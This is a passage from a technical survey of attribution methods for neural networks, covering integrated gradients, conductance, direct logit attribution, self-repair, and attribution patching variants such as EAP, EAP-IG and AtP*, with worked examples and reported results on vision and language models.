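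One can also fairly object that integrated gradients have a different purpose, which is to divide up the total change from the baseline. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) draws a similar distinction between SHAP scores, which must add up to the output, and counterfactual explanations, which show which features to change to get a different prediction. This objection defends the method, but it doesn't justify the common practice of using attributions to judge whether a feature has an effect. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival.

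For hidden units, the usual question is what happens if we replace the activation with its baseline value. With a single baseline, the theorem doesn't cover this question, because the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. The integrated gradients scores don't determine the answer either. At $(2, 1)$, both $\text{ReLU}(a-b)$ and the linear function $a-b$ give integrated gradients of 2 and $-1$, but removing $a$ lowers the output by 1 for the ReLU and by 2 for the linear function. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) makes the related point that integrated gradients give one number per feature and don't separate out interaction effects. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are strongly correlated.

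Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then evaluating the model directly at many points. This can take a lot of computation. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect whether a model responds to a 5 percent change in ten features, with over 90 percent sensitivity and no false alarms. This assumes that the model's output can't change faster than its input. For hidden units, patching is already a direct measurement of this kind.

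### Baselines and unrealistic activations

Every score from integrated gradients depends on the baseline. A unit whose activation equals its baseline gets a score of zero on the straight path, because the factor $h_i - h'_i$ is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird photographed against a black baseline image, where the bird's black pixels get no credit. An inactive hidden unit with a zero baseline also gets a score of zero, as it does with gradient times activation.

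Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing an input baseline that contains no signal and for which the network's score is near zero. They use a black image or, for text, vectors of zeros. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, they warn, because one could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the alteration.

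Conductance needs only one baseline input, from which the network computes a baseline for every layer. The scores in each layer therefore add up to the same total. Choosing a baseline for each layer separately can break this agreement. Apollo Research consider using the average activation over the data, but the average of one layer is generally not what the network computes from the average of the layer before. A baseline of zero has a similar problem with some functions. For example, a sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5. Apollo Research say they have no principled way to choose a baseline.

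The points between the baseline and the actual activations may also be unlike anything the network normally produces. Suppose units $a$ and $b$ are never active together, and we explain the change from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$ for the target $\min(a, b)$. The output is 0 at both ends, but the straight path passes through $(0.5,\ 0.5)$, where the output is 0.5. The resulting scores, 0.5 for $a$ and $-0.5$ for $b$, describe a response that never occurs on real inputs. Patching has the same problem, because switching on $b$ alone from $(1, 0)$ produces $(1, 1)$. Conductance uses only hidden states that some input produces, although that input can itself be unusual, such as a nearly black photograph.

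### Steps and computing time

Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral by dividing the path into equal steps and averaging the gradients at the end of each step. With a single step, this is gradient times activation. They report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5 percent of the correct total, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off.

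For the saturated function $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, whose exact score is 0.993, the choice of sampling points matters as much as their number:

| Steps | Gradient at the end of each step | Gradient at the middle of each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.410 |
| 5 | 0.578 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.766 | 0.983 |
| 50 | 0.944 | 0.993 |

Five midpoints are more accurate here than fifty endpoints. Checking the sum is useful, but it can miss errors in individual scores that cancel out.

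Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, which together score the whole layer. As one commenter on Apollo Research's post pointed out, patching takes less compute when measuring one unit, because it needs only a single forward pass. Integrated gradients take far less compute when scoring thousands of units, since the number of passes depends on the number of steps, not the number of units. EAP-IG, a method for finding circuits in language models, relies on this advantage.

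Conductance used to be slower. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one experiment to 100 images because their implementation scaled poorly. Lundstrom and colleagues describe a faster procedure, which they credit to later work by Shrikumar and others. It runs the network at successive points of the input path, records how much each hidden unit changes at each step, and multiplies that change by the gradient:

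$$\text{conductance}_j \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial h_j}\Big|_{k}\,\big(h_j^{(k)} - h_j^{(k-1)}\big).$$

One backward pass per step then covers every unit in the layer.

### Results in trained networks

Integrating gradients didn't improve the match with single ablations in Dhamdhere and colleagues' experiments. In the GoogLeNet test described earlier, the correlation with the fall in the logit was 0.92 for gradient times activation and 0.79 for conductance. On a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.88. This kind of test favours gradient times activation, as we saw. We should also expect a lower correlation from conductance because it divides joint effects, so its scores needn't match individual effects.

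Conductance did better than gradient times activation at choosing channels that characterise a class. For each set of five ImageNet classes, a simple linear classifier was trained on only the chosen channels. With five channels, the classifier was right 68.9 percent of the time for conductance and 56.9 percent for gradient times activation. With 20 channels, the gap narrowed to 87.8 percent against 84.4 percent. Removing an average of 3.7 high-conductance channels was enough to change GoogLeNet's prediction.

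Lundstrom and colleagues averaged each unit's conductance over the training images of a ResNet-152, another image classifier, and then removed units in order of that average. In an early convolutional layer, accuracy collapsed quickly when they removed the highest-scoring units first, and held up better than with a random order when they removed the lowest-scoring first. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference. They suggest that importance is spread evenly there because the network has to distinguish 1,000 classes.

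Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) applied integrated gradients on a much larger scale in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. Their method, CODEC, scores the hidden channels of ResNet-50 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using ten steps and each image's highest logit as the target. They summed each channel's scores over positions and trained a sparse autoencoder on the sums to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together, which they call modes. For comparison, they trained another autoencoder on the activations.

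To test the modes, they found the one most correlated with each class and removed its most heavily weighted channels. Removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow", greatly reduced accuracy on that class and had little effect on others. Keeping only those channels left a network that could recognise almost nothing except black widows. Across all 1,000 classes, modes based on contributions identified the channels a class depends on more reliably than modes based on activations, and they eliminated a class with fewer removals. The effect of removing channels increased sharply between the network's sixth and seventh blocks.

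This is good evidence that contributions are a better guide to ablation than activations, which don't show whether a channel supports or opposes a class. It is weaker evidence for integrated gradients specifically, because the ablation test compared them with activations, not with gradient times activation. Contribution scores also have a built-in advantage in matching modes to classes, since the gradient depends on which class the network predicted. The ablation results don't have this problem, because they measure what the network does after the channels are removed.

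The ten steps took 4.1 hours for the whole image set, compared with 1.3 hours for a version of gradient times activation. The relative difference was larger on Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, where integrated gradients took about 8 seconds per input and the other method took 0.72. Melander and colleagues measured only the running time on Gemma-3n and didn't look for modes.

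Melander and colleagues also tried CODEC on a vision transformer. Modes based on contributions again did better than modes based on activations, but the effects were weaker than in ResNet-50. In the deeper half of the transformer, removing an activation-based mode's channels from the residual stream harmed other classes more than the class the mode matched. They suggest that some channels represent a class strongly while pushing the output away from it. Removing the entire MLP from one block lowered performance by only about 10 percent, because the residual stream carries information past it. Removing neurons from that block could therefore have had only a small effect, even if they had been ranked perfectly.

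## How is linear attribution used in language models, and what does it miss?

Researchers apply linear attribution to language models in two main ways. Direct logit attribution computes how much a component's output adds to a logit if nothing later in the network changes in response. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect that activation patching would measure, which includes those later changes. Explaining where each method goes wrong requires more detail about how a transformer computes.

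### Inside a transformer

At each token position, the residual stream (the running vector that all components share) starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and every attention head and MLP block adds its output to it. If $c_i$ is what component $i$ adds at the last position, counting the embedding as a component, then the final stream is $r = \sum_i c_i$. Leaving out some learned constants, the logit of token $y$ is

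$$\text{logit}_y = \frac{w_y \cdot r}{S},$$

where $w_y$ is a learned vector for $y$ and $S$ is a normalisation factor proportional to the length of $r$.

At each position, an attention head computes three vectors from the stream: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at another gives an attention score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, passed through a linear map. Queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head takes information from, and values determine what it takes. An MLP neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream at its own position, applies a nonlinear function such as GELU, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

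Much of the evidence comes from two tasks. *Indirect object identification* is the Mary-and-John task from earlier, with prompts that end in words like "John gave a bottle of milk to". In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) change the second "John" to a third name in the counterfactual input, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. In the *Greater-Than* task, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any ending above 41 is correct. The target is the total probability of endings 42 to 99 minus that of 00 to 41. The counterfactual start year is 1701, which leads the model to give endings that would be too early for 1741.

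### Direct logit attribution

If we hold $S$ at its value in the actual run, the logit splits into one term per component:

$$\text{logit}_y = \sum_i \frac{w_y \cdot c_i}{S}.$$

Each term is the *direct effect* of its component. For a logit difference, we replace $w_y$ with $w_{\text{Mary}} - w_{\text{John}}$. The direct effect is gradient times activation for the step from the final stream to the logit, which is linear once $S$ is fixed. One forward pass gives the direct effect of every component.

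A component's direct effect excludes anything later components do with its output. A head that detects the repeated name at the second "John" has no direct effect, because only components at the last position add directly to the final stream at that position. Ablation measures the *total effect*, which also includes the indirect routes.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy model to show how a component's direct effect on the output can differ from the effect of setting its contribution to zero. The component contributes $x$, which is normally $u$, and a later component adds $f(x)$, so the output is $x + f(x)$. With *erasure*, $f(x) = -x$. With *self-repair*, $f(x)$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise. If $u = 2$, the first component has a direct effect of 2 in both cases, but setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged, at 0 with erasure and at 2 with self-repair.

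### A head that later heads erase

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that later heads erase an earlier head's output in GELU-4L, a four-layer transformer. They measured how much of a head's output $b$ remains in the residual stream $a$ with the ratio $a \cdot b / |b|^2$, which is 1 when the output is fully present. For L0H2, a head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads added vectors pointing the opposite way, which removed about 91 percent of L0H2's output. When the researchers subtracted L0H2's output from what those heads used to compute their values, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on L0H2's output.

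Direct logit attribution gives L0H2 and the erasing heads large scores of opposite sign. Across 30 text samples, the scores had a correlation of $-0.70$, and the erasing heads cancelled on average 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

The researchers then looked for prompts where this would mislead someone. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model's logit for "bottom" is 1.07 higher than its logit for "top", and L0H2 gets a substantial positive score. L0H2's output points towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, so the score could wrongly suggest that the head helped work out the answer. When the researchers fed L0H2 unrelated text instead, its score hardly changed, whereas the scores of the other top heads changed a great deal.

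Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model and chose their four test words to match L0H2's output, so their result shows that the error can happen but not how often. They suggest averaging over prompts with different correct answers to cancel a constant push towards one word. They also suggest checking with activation patching.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one layer at a time by replacing its activations with activations from other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect. We might expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also damage later layers.

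Later layers were compensating for the ablated ones. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, the direct effect of attention layer 20 increased, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, lowered it less. These responses were strongest when middle layers were ablated, and there they restored most of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout (random disabling of units), so dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause of backup behaviour, can't be the general explanation.

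Some compensation comes from components that normally work against the answer. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined GPT-2 small on indirect object identification after ablating three of the heads that copy the right name. Two "negative" heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair. These heads normally push down a name that the model is already predicting, so they push it down less when the ablation weakens that prediction.

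*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) studied single attention heads on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair appeared in models of several families and sizes, mostly in later layers, but it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original direct effect, so removing a head that seemed helpful improved the prediction.

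Part of the repair involves no other component. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, so the normalisation factor falls from $S$ to some smaller $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer of a model where no MLP block reads its output, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}.$$

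Suppose the logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 percent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 percent of self-repair. They also show that zero ablation can greatly change the scale, which is another reason to prefer replacement activations from real text.

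A component's direct effect is what it adds in the intact network, and its total effect is what the network would lose without it. Neither is the component's "true" importance. Direct effects take little compute to calculate, so researchers have focused on approximating total effects.

### Attribution patching

If $n(x)$ and $n(x')$ are a component's activations on the original and counterfactual inputs, its attribution patching score is

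$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial T}{\partial n}\bigg|_{x}.$$

This is gradient times activation with the counterfactual value as the baseline. The method runs the model on the counterfactual input, then on the original input, and saves every activation from both runs. One backward pass from the target $T$ gives its gradient with respect to every activation. Each component's score takes one subtraction and one dot product.

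Nanda describes the reverse procedure, which starts from the counterfactual run and estimates the effect of restoring original activations. He presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, which researchers check by patching the top-scoring components. This exposes false positives. False negatives are worse because researchers don't check low-scoring components.

Nanda found the linear approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the whole residual stream at a position. Normalisation is one reason. Suppose the rest of the network only rescales a vector to length 1, and patching changes the vector from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. The correct output is $(0, 1)$, but the linear estimate is $(1, 1)$. Holding the normalisation factor fixed gives the right answer here. But if patching changes the vector from $(1, 0)$ to $(1.1, 0)$,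 the correct output is still $(1, 0)$. The ordinary linear estimate is then exact, while fixing the factor gives $(1.1, 0)$. Kramár and colleagues concluded from this toy case that fixing the factor probably helps for whole residual streams but mostly hurts for small components. They didn't test this on a trained model.

### From components to connections

Circuits consist of connections as well as components, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP blocks. *Edge attribution patching*, or EAP, scores the connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

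$$\big(u(x') - u(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial T}{\partial (\text{input of } v)}\bigg|_{x}.$$

One backward pass is still enough. The input to $v$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, so the gradient is the same for every connection that ends at $v$.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* tested how well EAP recovered circuits that people had found by hand, compared with ACDC, a slower method that removes connections by activation patching. EAP did best on two of three tasks. On the third, ACDC did better when it used a different target, the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. EAP can't use that target because the divergence is at its minimum of zero when nothing has been patched. Its gradient there is therefore zero, which makes every EAP score zero.

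EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the measured patching effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were on average about twice as large as those effects. When the researchers gradually moved some of the worst-estimated connections, all of which started at the embeddings, from their original to their counterfactual values, the target changed quickly at first and then levelled off. The researchers recommend using EAP to discard most connections and ACDC to examine the rest.

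### Saturated attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching ranks low despite their large patching effects. They found two common causes of these errors and proposed a fix for each, calling the modified method AtP\*.

The first cause is saturation in the attention softmax. If we vary one key and hold the others fixed, the weight on that position is a sigmoid of its attention score, up to a constant shift. Suppose the shifted score is 6 on the original input and $-2$ on the counterfactual one, and the target rises by 3 for each unit of attention weight:

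| | Change in attention weight | Change in target |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | $0.119 - 0.998 = -0.878$ | $-2.63$ |
| Attribution patching | $-8 \times 0.0025 = -0.020$ | $-0.06$ |

The estimate is about 45 times too small, because the slope at a score of 6 is nearly zero.

The fix is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for the steps after it. For a query, we compute new attention weights from the counterfactual query and the original keys, then multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of the target with respect to those weights. In the example this gives $-2.63$, which is exact because we assumed that the target is linear in the weight.

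Keys are harder because each key affects the attention of every later position. Replacing one key at a time and recalculating directly takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square by using the fact that when one key changes, the weights on all the other positions keep their proportions to one another. If the weight on the changed position goes from $p$ to $p'$, the others are all multiplied by $(1-p')/(1-p)$, so they don't have to be recomputed individually. The repair takes less compute than two forward passes.

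### Effects that cancel

The second cause is cancellation. An activation can raise the target directly and lower it through a later layer, as with the erased head in GELU-4L. If the two effects are nearly equal in size, a small error in one can make the estimate of their difference useless.

Suppose an activation $a$ adds $5a$ to the target directly, and a later layer responds by subtracting $4.05a + 0.45a^2$. The original value is $a = 1$ and the counterfactual value is $a = 0$.

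| | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | $-5$ | $+4.50$ | $-0.50$ |
| Attribution patching | $-5$ | $+4.95$ | $-0.05$ |

The estimated indirect effect is only 10 percent too large, but the estimated total effect is a tenth of its true value. This error occurs even though nothing is saturated and each path looks nearly linear on its own.

The repair, *GradDrop*, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. If $\hat I_\ell(n)$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ dropped, the new score is

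$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_\ell(n)\big|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the component's own layer gives zero. In a ten-layer version of the example, dropping the later layer leaves the direct effect, 5, and dropping any of the eight uninvolved layers leaves 0.05. The score is $(5 + 8 \times 0.05)/9 = 0.6$, which is close to the true size of 0.5 partly by luck, since with 40 layers it would be 0.18. GradDrop moves cancelled components up the ranking but doesn't measure their effects.

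To check whether cancellation caused the false negatives, Kramár and colleagues took the three neurons with the worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected and divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. This ratio is 10 in the toy example. Two of the neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so if cancellation caused its false negative, the cancellation must have been between two indirect routes.

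GradDrop may also recover some components whose patching effect is small because of self-repair, since one of its terms ignores how a given later layer reacts.

A component's effects can also cancel when averaged across prompts, if it raises the target on some and lowers it on others. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute value of each estimate before averaging.

### How well the rankings work

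Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They ranked neurons on a prompt that gives a city and asks for its country (Barcelona, with Beijing as the counterfactual). They scored each neuron after its nonlinear function, which makes the rest of the network closer to a linear function of the neuron's value. On indirect object identification, they ranked the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads. They counted each component separately at each token position.

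They measured the total computation needed to find the components with the largest true effects. A method first ranks the components, then patches them from the top down until it has reached all of the $K$ most important ones. A single false negative can therefore add a lot of computation. The alternatives were patching components in random order, in blocks, and in random subsets.

Plain attribution patching clearly beat these alternatives, and AtP\* improved on it. For attention in the 12-billion-parameter model, most of the gain came from recomputing the softmax. Many of the worst false negatives had been queries and keys whose replacement changed the attention weights a lot. For neurons, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the largest false negatives. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on a randomly chosen pair of unrelated prompts, so its success doesn't depend on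 a carefully matched counterfactual.

GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. They therefore recommend AtP\* for single pairs, but only the softmax repair for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons when averaging over many pairs. AtP\* did notably worse when they restored original activations in a counterfactual run instead of damaging an original run, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

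These results assess only how well AtP\* ranks effects. Kramár and colleagues didn't report how close the estimated effects were to the true ones, and they didn't count false positives, which their procedure removes by patching. Their results therefore don't support AtP\* scores published without the patching step.

### A bound on what remains missed

No repair guarantees that the ranking includes every important component, and patching every component to check would use the compute that attribution is meant to save. Kramár and colleagues instead patch random subsets, including each component with a small probability $p$, such as 1 percent. They compare the average change in the target when a component is in the subset with the average when it isn't. If effects are additive, the difference estimates the component's own effect, and every run provides information about every component.

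They then suppose that some component outside, say, the top 1,024 has an effect of at least $\theta$, and use a t-test to try to reject this. The bound is the smallest $\theta$ they can reject for all the remaining components. The procedure found a large false negative fairly early in one example, and in another, which had none, the bound kept shrinking as they collected more data.

The test assumes that the data are roughly normal and that effects roughly add up. If pairs of components interact, the estimate is off by $p$ times the sum of the component's interactions. The estimate is therefore reliable for single-component effects when $p$ is small, but the bound is of little use for detecting redundancy. If removing two interchangeable units together lowers the output by 1, as in the ceiling function at $(1, 1)$, the estimate for each would be only $-0.01$ with $p = 0.01$.

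### Averaging along a path

AtP\* repairs specific parts of the calculation. EAP-IG, the method of Hanna and colleagues, replaces the single gradient with an average. It blends the embeddings $e$ of the original prompt with the embeddings $e'$ of the counterfactual one, runs the model on $m$ blends, and scores a connection as

$$\big(u(x') - u(x)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial T}{\partial(\text{input of } v)}\bigg|_{e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}.$$

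The method uses $m = 5$, so in theory it takes roughly five times as long as EAP. It also allows KL divergence as a target, because the gradient is no longer zero at the blended inputs.

Despite its name, EAP-IG doesn't have the completeness property of integrated gradients. Like conductance, it follows the path of the input, but it multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, whereas conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change at that step. In the earlier example where $a = x$, $b = \text{ReLU}(2x-1)$ and the target is $\min(a+b, 1)$, the average gradient for each unit is $2/3$ as $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Each activation changes by 1, so each unit scores $2/3$. The scores add up to $4/3$, although the target changes by only 1.

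Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. They kept the connections each method selected, replaced all others with counterfactual activations, and measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance on counterfactual inputs.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | EAP and EAP-IG both levelled off near 0.6; circuits from real patching soon passed 0.8 |
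| Gender bias in pronouns | Both slightly worse than real patching in smaller circuits |
| Greater-Than | EAP-IG about 0.1 better than EAP in small circuits |
| Country of a capital city | EAP-IG at least 0.2 better at every size |
| Subject-verb agreement | EAP completely unfaithful below 1,000 connections |
| Category of a word | EAP-IG far better; with KL divergence, fully faithful at 2,000 connections |

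On subject-verb agreement, EAP missed the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP block, which is essential for a faithful circuit. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming connections, and once the researchers removed these heads, its circuits of 100 and 200 connections were empty.

The reason for the improvement is less clear, and a gain in faithfulness does not prove that attribution is more accurate. EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching effects on every task, always higher than EAP's. But its errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP's ranking of all connections agreed better with patching. EAP-IG was better mainly at picking out the top 50 or so connections. On the word-category task, its most faithful circuit outperformed those from real patching, which may mean that it left out connections that work against the right answer.

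Even an averaged gradient can be a poor estimate if much of the path is flat, as Zhang and colleagues found for the GPT-2 connection described earlier. Their method, EAP-GP, builds the path step by step from the original activation, each time moving in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared difference between the model's current output and its counterfactual output. The score is the total change in the activation times the average gradient at the points visited. They report gains in faithfulness of up to 17.7 percent over earlier gradient-based methods on the same six tasks, with three sizes of GPT-2.

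The update rule rescales every step to a fixed length, so the path keeps moving where the gradient is small. But the rule gives no direction where the output is completely flat, and it does not guarantee that the path ends at the counterfactual activation. Like EAP-IG, the method does not satisfy completeness. Other researchers keep the single gradient and add second-order corrections. The circuits that all these methods find can be unstable.

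EAP-IG is still used on newer models. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, applied it to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to study how adding a fixed vector to a model's activations changes its behaviour. Almost none of the top-scoring connections led to queries or keys. Saturated attention could produce the same pattern, so the low scores alone don't show that the vector works without changing where the heads attend. But Cheng and colleagues also froze all the attention scores at their values without the vector, and the vector's performance fell by only 8.83 percent.

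## How large is the error, and can it be predicted?

Attribution patching treats the target as a linear function of each activation, so its error depends on how much the function curves between the original activation and the counterfactual one. Zhang and Wang derive a formula for this error, use part of it to correct the estimates, and test the correction on five model families.

### The error formula

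Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original input, $\delta$ the change that patching makes to it, and $T(a)$ the target as a function of this activation, with everything downstream recomputed. The attribution patching estimate is $\nabla T(a)\cdot\delta$. By Taylor's theorem, its error is

$$T(a+\delta)-T(a)-\nabla T(a)\cdot\delta=\int_0^1(1-t)\,\delta^\top H(a+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt.$$

Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the target with respect to the activation's entries, and $\delta^\top H\delta$ measures how fast the slope changes along the direction of the patch. If $H$ were the same along the whole path, the integral would be $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$. In general there is also a remainder $\Phi$:

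$$\text{error}=\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(a)\,\delta+\Phi.$$

Suppose $H$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. After a fraction $t$ of the path it has changed by at most $Lt\lVert\delta\rVert$, so

$$|\Phi|\le L\lVert\delta\rVert^3\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt=\frac{L\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}.$$

Halving the patch divides the quadratic term by four and the bound on the remainder by eight. The quadratic term is therefore nearly the whole error for small patches, but the remainder may dominate for large ones.

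The derivation needs a smooth activation function. In a ReLU network the quadratic term is almost always zero, so it doesn't capture the effect of a patch that switches a unit on. The models in these tests use smooth functions such as GELU.

Zhang and Wang estimated $L$ by measuring the curvature at three points on each path. With that estimate, the bound held for 82 percent of head-and-prompt pairs in GPT-2 small and 95 percent in Gemma-2-2B. The bound can fail because the curvature may change faster between the three points than at them.

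### Computing the quadratic term

An activation vector with 4,096 entries has a Hessian with about 17 million, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. A first backward pass gives the gradient $g=\nabla T(a)$. The dot product $g\cdot\delta$ is a single number that depends on $a$, and a second backward pass gives the gradient of that number, which is $H\delta$. This is a *Hessian-vector product*. The corrected estimate is

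$$g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta\cdot H\delta.$$

For example, suppose $T=ab$ and we patch $(a,b)$ as one component from $(2,3)$ to $(0,0)$. The gradient is $(3,2)$ and the change is $(-2,-3)$, so attribution patching gives $-12$, twice the true effect of $-6$. The Hessian-vector product is $(-3,-2)$, and half its dot product with the change is $6$. Adding this to $-12$ gives a corrected estimate of $-6$, which is exact because $ab$ has no terms above second order.

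For larger patches, Zhang and Wang divide the change into $K$ equal steps, recompute the gradient and the Hessian-vector product at the start of each, and add up the results. Each step has a remainder of at most $L(\lVert\delta\rVert/K)^3/6$, so the total is at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/(6K^2)$, a bound 25 times smaller with five steps than with one.

They also define a *reliability score*, the size of the quadratic term relative to the plain estimate:

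$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}.$$

A score of 0.1 means that the correction would change the estimate by 10 percent. Above 1, the correction could reverse its sign.

### Four patches to a sigmoid

The attention weight on one position, as we saw, is a sigmoid of its attention score, up to a constant shift. Here are the estimates for four patches:

| Patch | True change | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five steps | Reliability score |
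|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | $-0.453$ | $-0.136$ | $-0.320$ | $-0.454$ | 1.4 |
| 6 to 0 | $-0.498$ | $-0.015$ | $-0.059$ | $-0.488$ | 3.0 |
| $-3$ to 7 | 0.952 | 0.452 | 2.496 | 0.967 | 4.5 |
| 0 to 6 | 0.498 | 1.500 | 1.500 | 0.508 | 0 |

The one-step correction removes more than half of the error when starting from 3, but still misses 88 percent of the change when starting from 6. The slope and the curvature are both close to zero at 6, so any estimate that uses only derivatives at the starting point fails when saturation is this deep.

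In the patch from $-3$ to 7, the correction makes the estimate worse. The sigmoid is getting steeper at $-3$, and the correction extrapolates that increase in slope at the same rate up to 7, but the sigmoid's output levels off at 1. In the last row, the curvature at the starting point is zero, so the correction does nothing and the score is a perfect 0, even though the estimate is three times too large.

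Five steps work well in all four cases because they sample the part of the curve where the output changes.

### Errors in trained models

Zhang and Wang tested GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification (the "name task" below), Greater-Than and completing factual statements. To make the counterfactual input, they swapped names in the name task and replaced one early token with a random one in the other two. The target was the log-probability of the correct next token.

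Their main measure is the *top-5 relative error*. They patch every attention head, take the five with the largest measured effects, average the absolute errors of the estimates for those five, and divide by the range of the measured effects.

| Model and task | Plain estimate | One-step correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
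| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Zhang and Wang also report that one step reduces the error for attention heads by 72 to 90 percent. That range matches the medians over all heads, most of which have small effects. For the five most important heads, one step reduced the error by only 34 percent for GPT-2 on the name task and 17 percent for Gemma-2-2B on facts.

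The error depends strongly on the size of the component. The median error of the plain estimate was between 4 and 8 percent for single heads, but about 45 percent for the whole residual stream in Pythia-410M and for whole MLP layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This agrees with Nanda's findings. For sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2, the plain estimates correlated with the measured effects at above 0.999.

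The error also depends on the target. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, it was 33 percent for the correct token's logit and 41 percent for its log-probability, because the final softmax adds more curvature.

Attribution patching that works well on one kind of model may be inaccurate on another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared it with activation patching in the robot-control model π0.5 and found a correlation of 0.09, which is not distinguishable from zero. Attribution patching predicted that directional changes would have the largest positive effect of any type of change, but their measured effect was negative.

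### The overshoot and the factual tasks

On the name task with Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to patches that are too large for a quadratic approximation, as in the sigmoid patch from $-3$ to 7. Using three or more steps removes the overshoot, and using more than ten brings little further gain.

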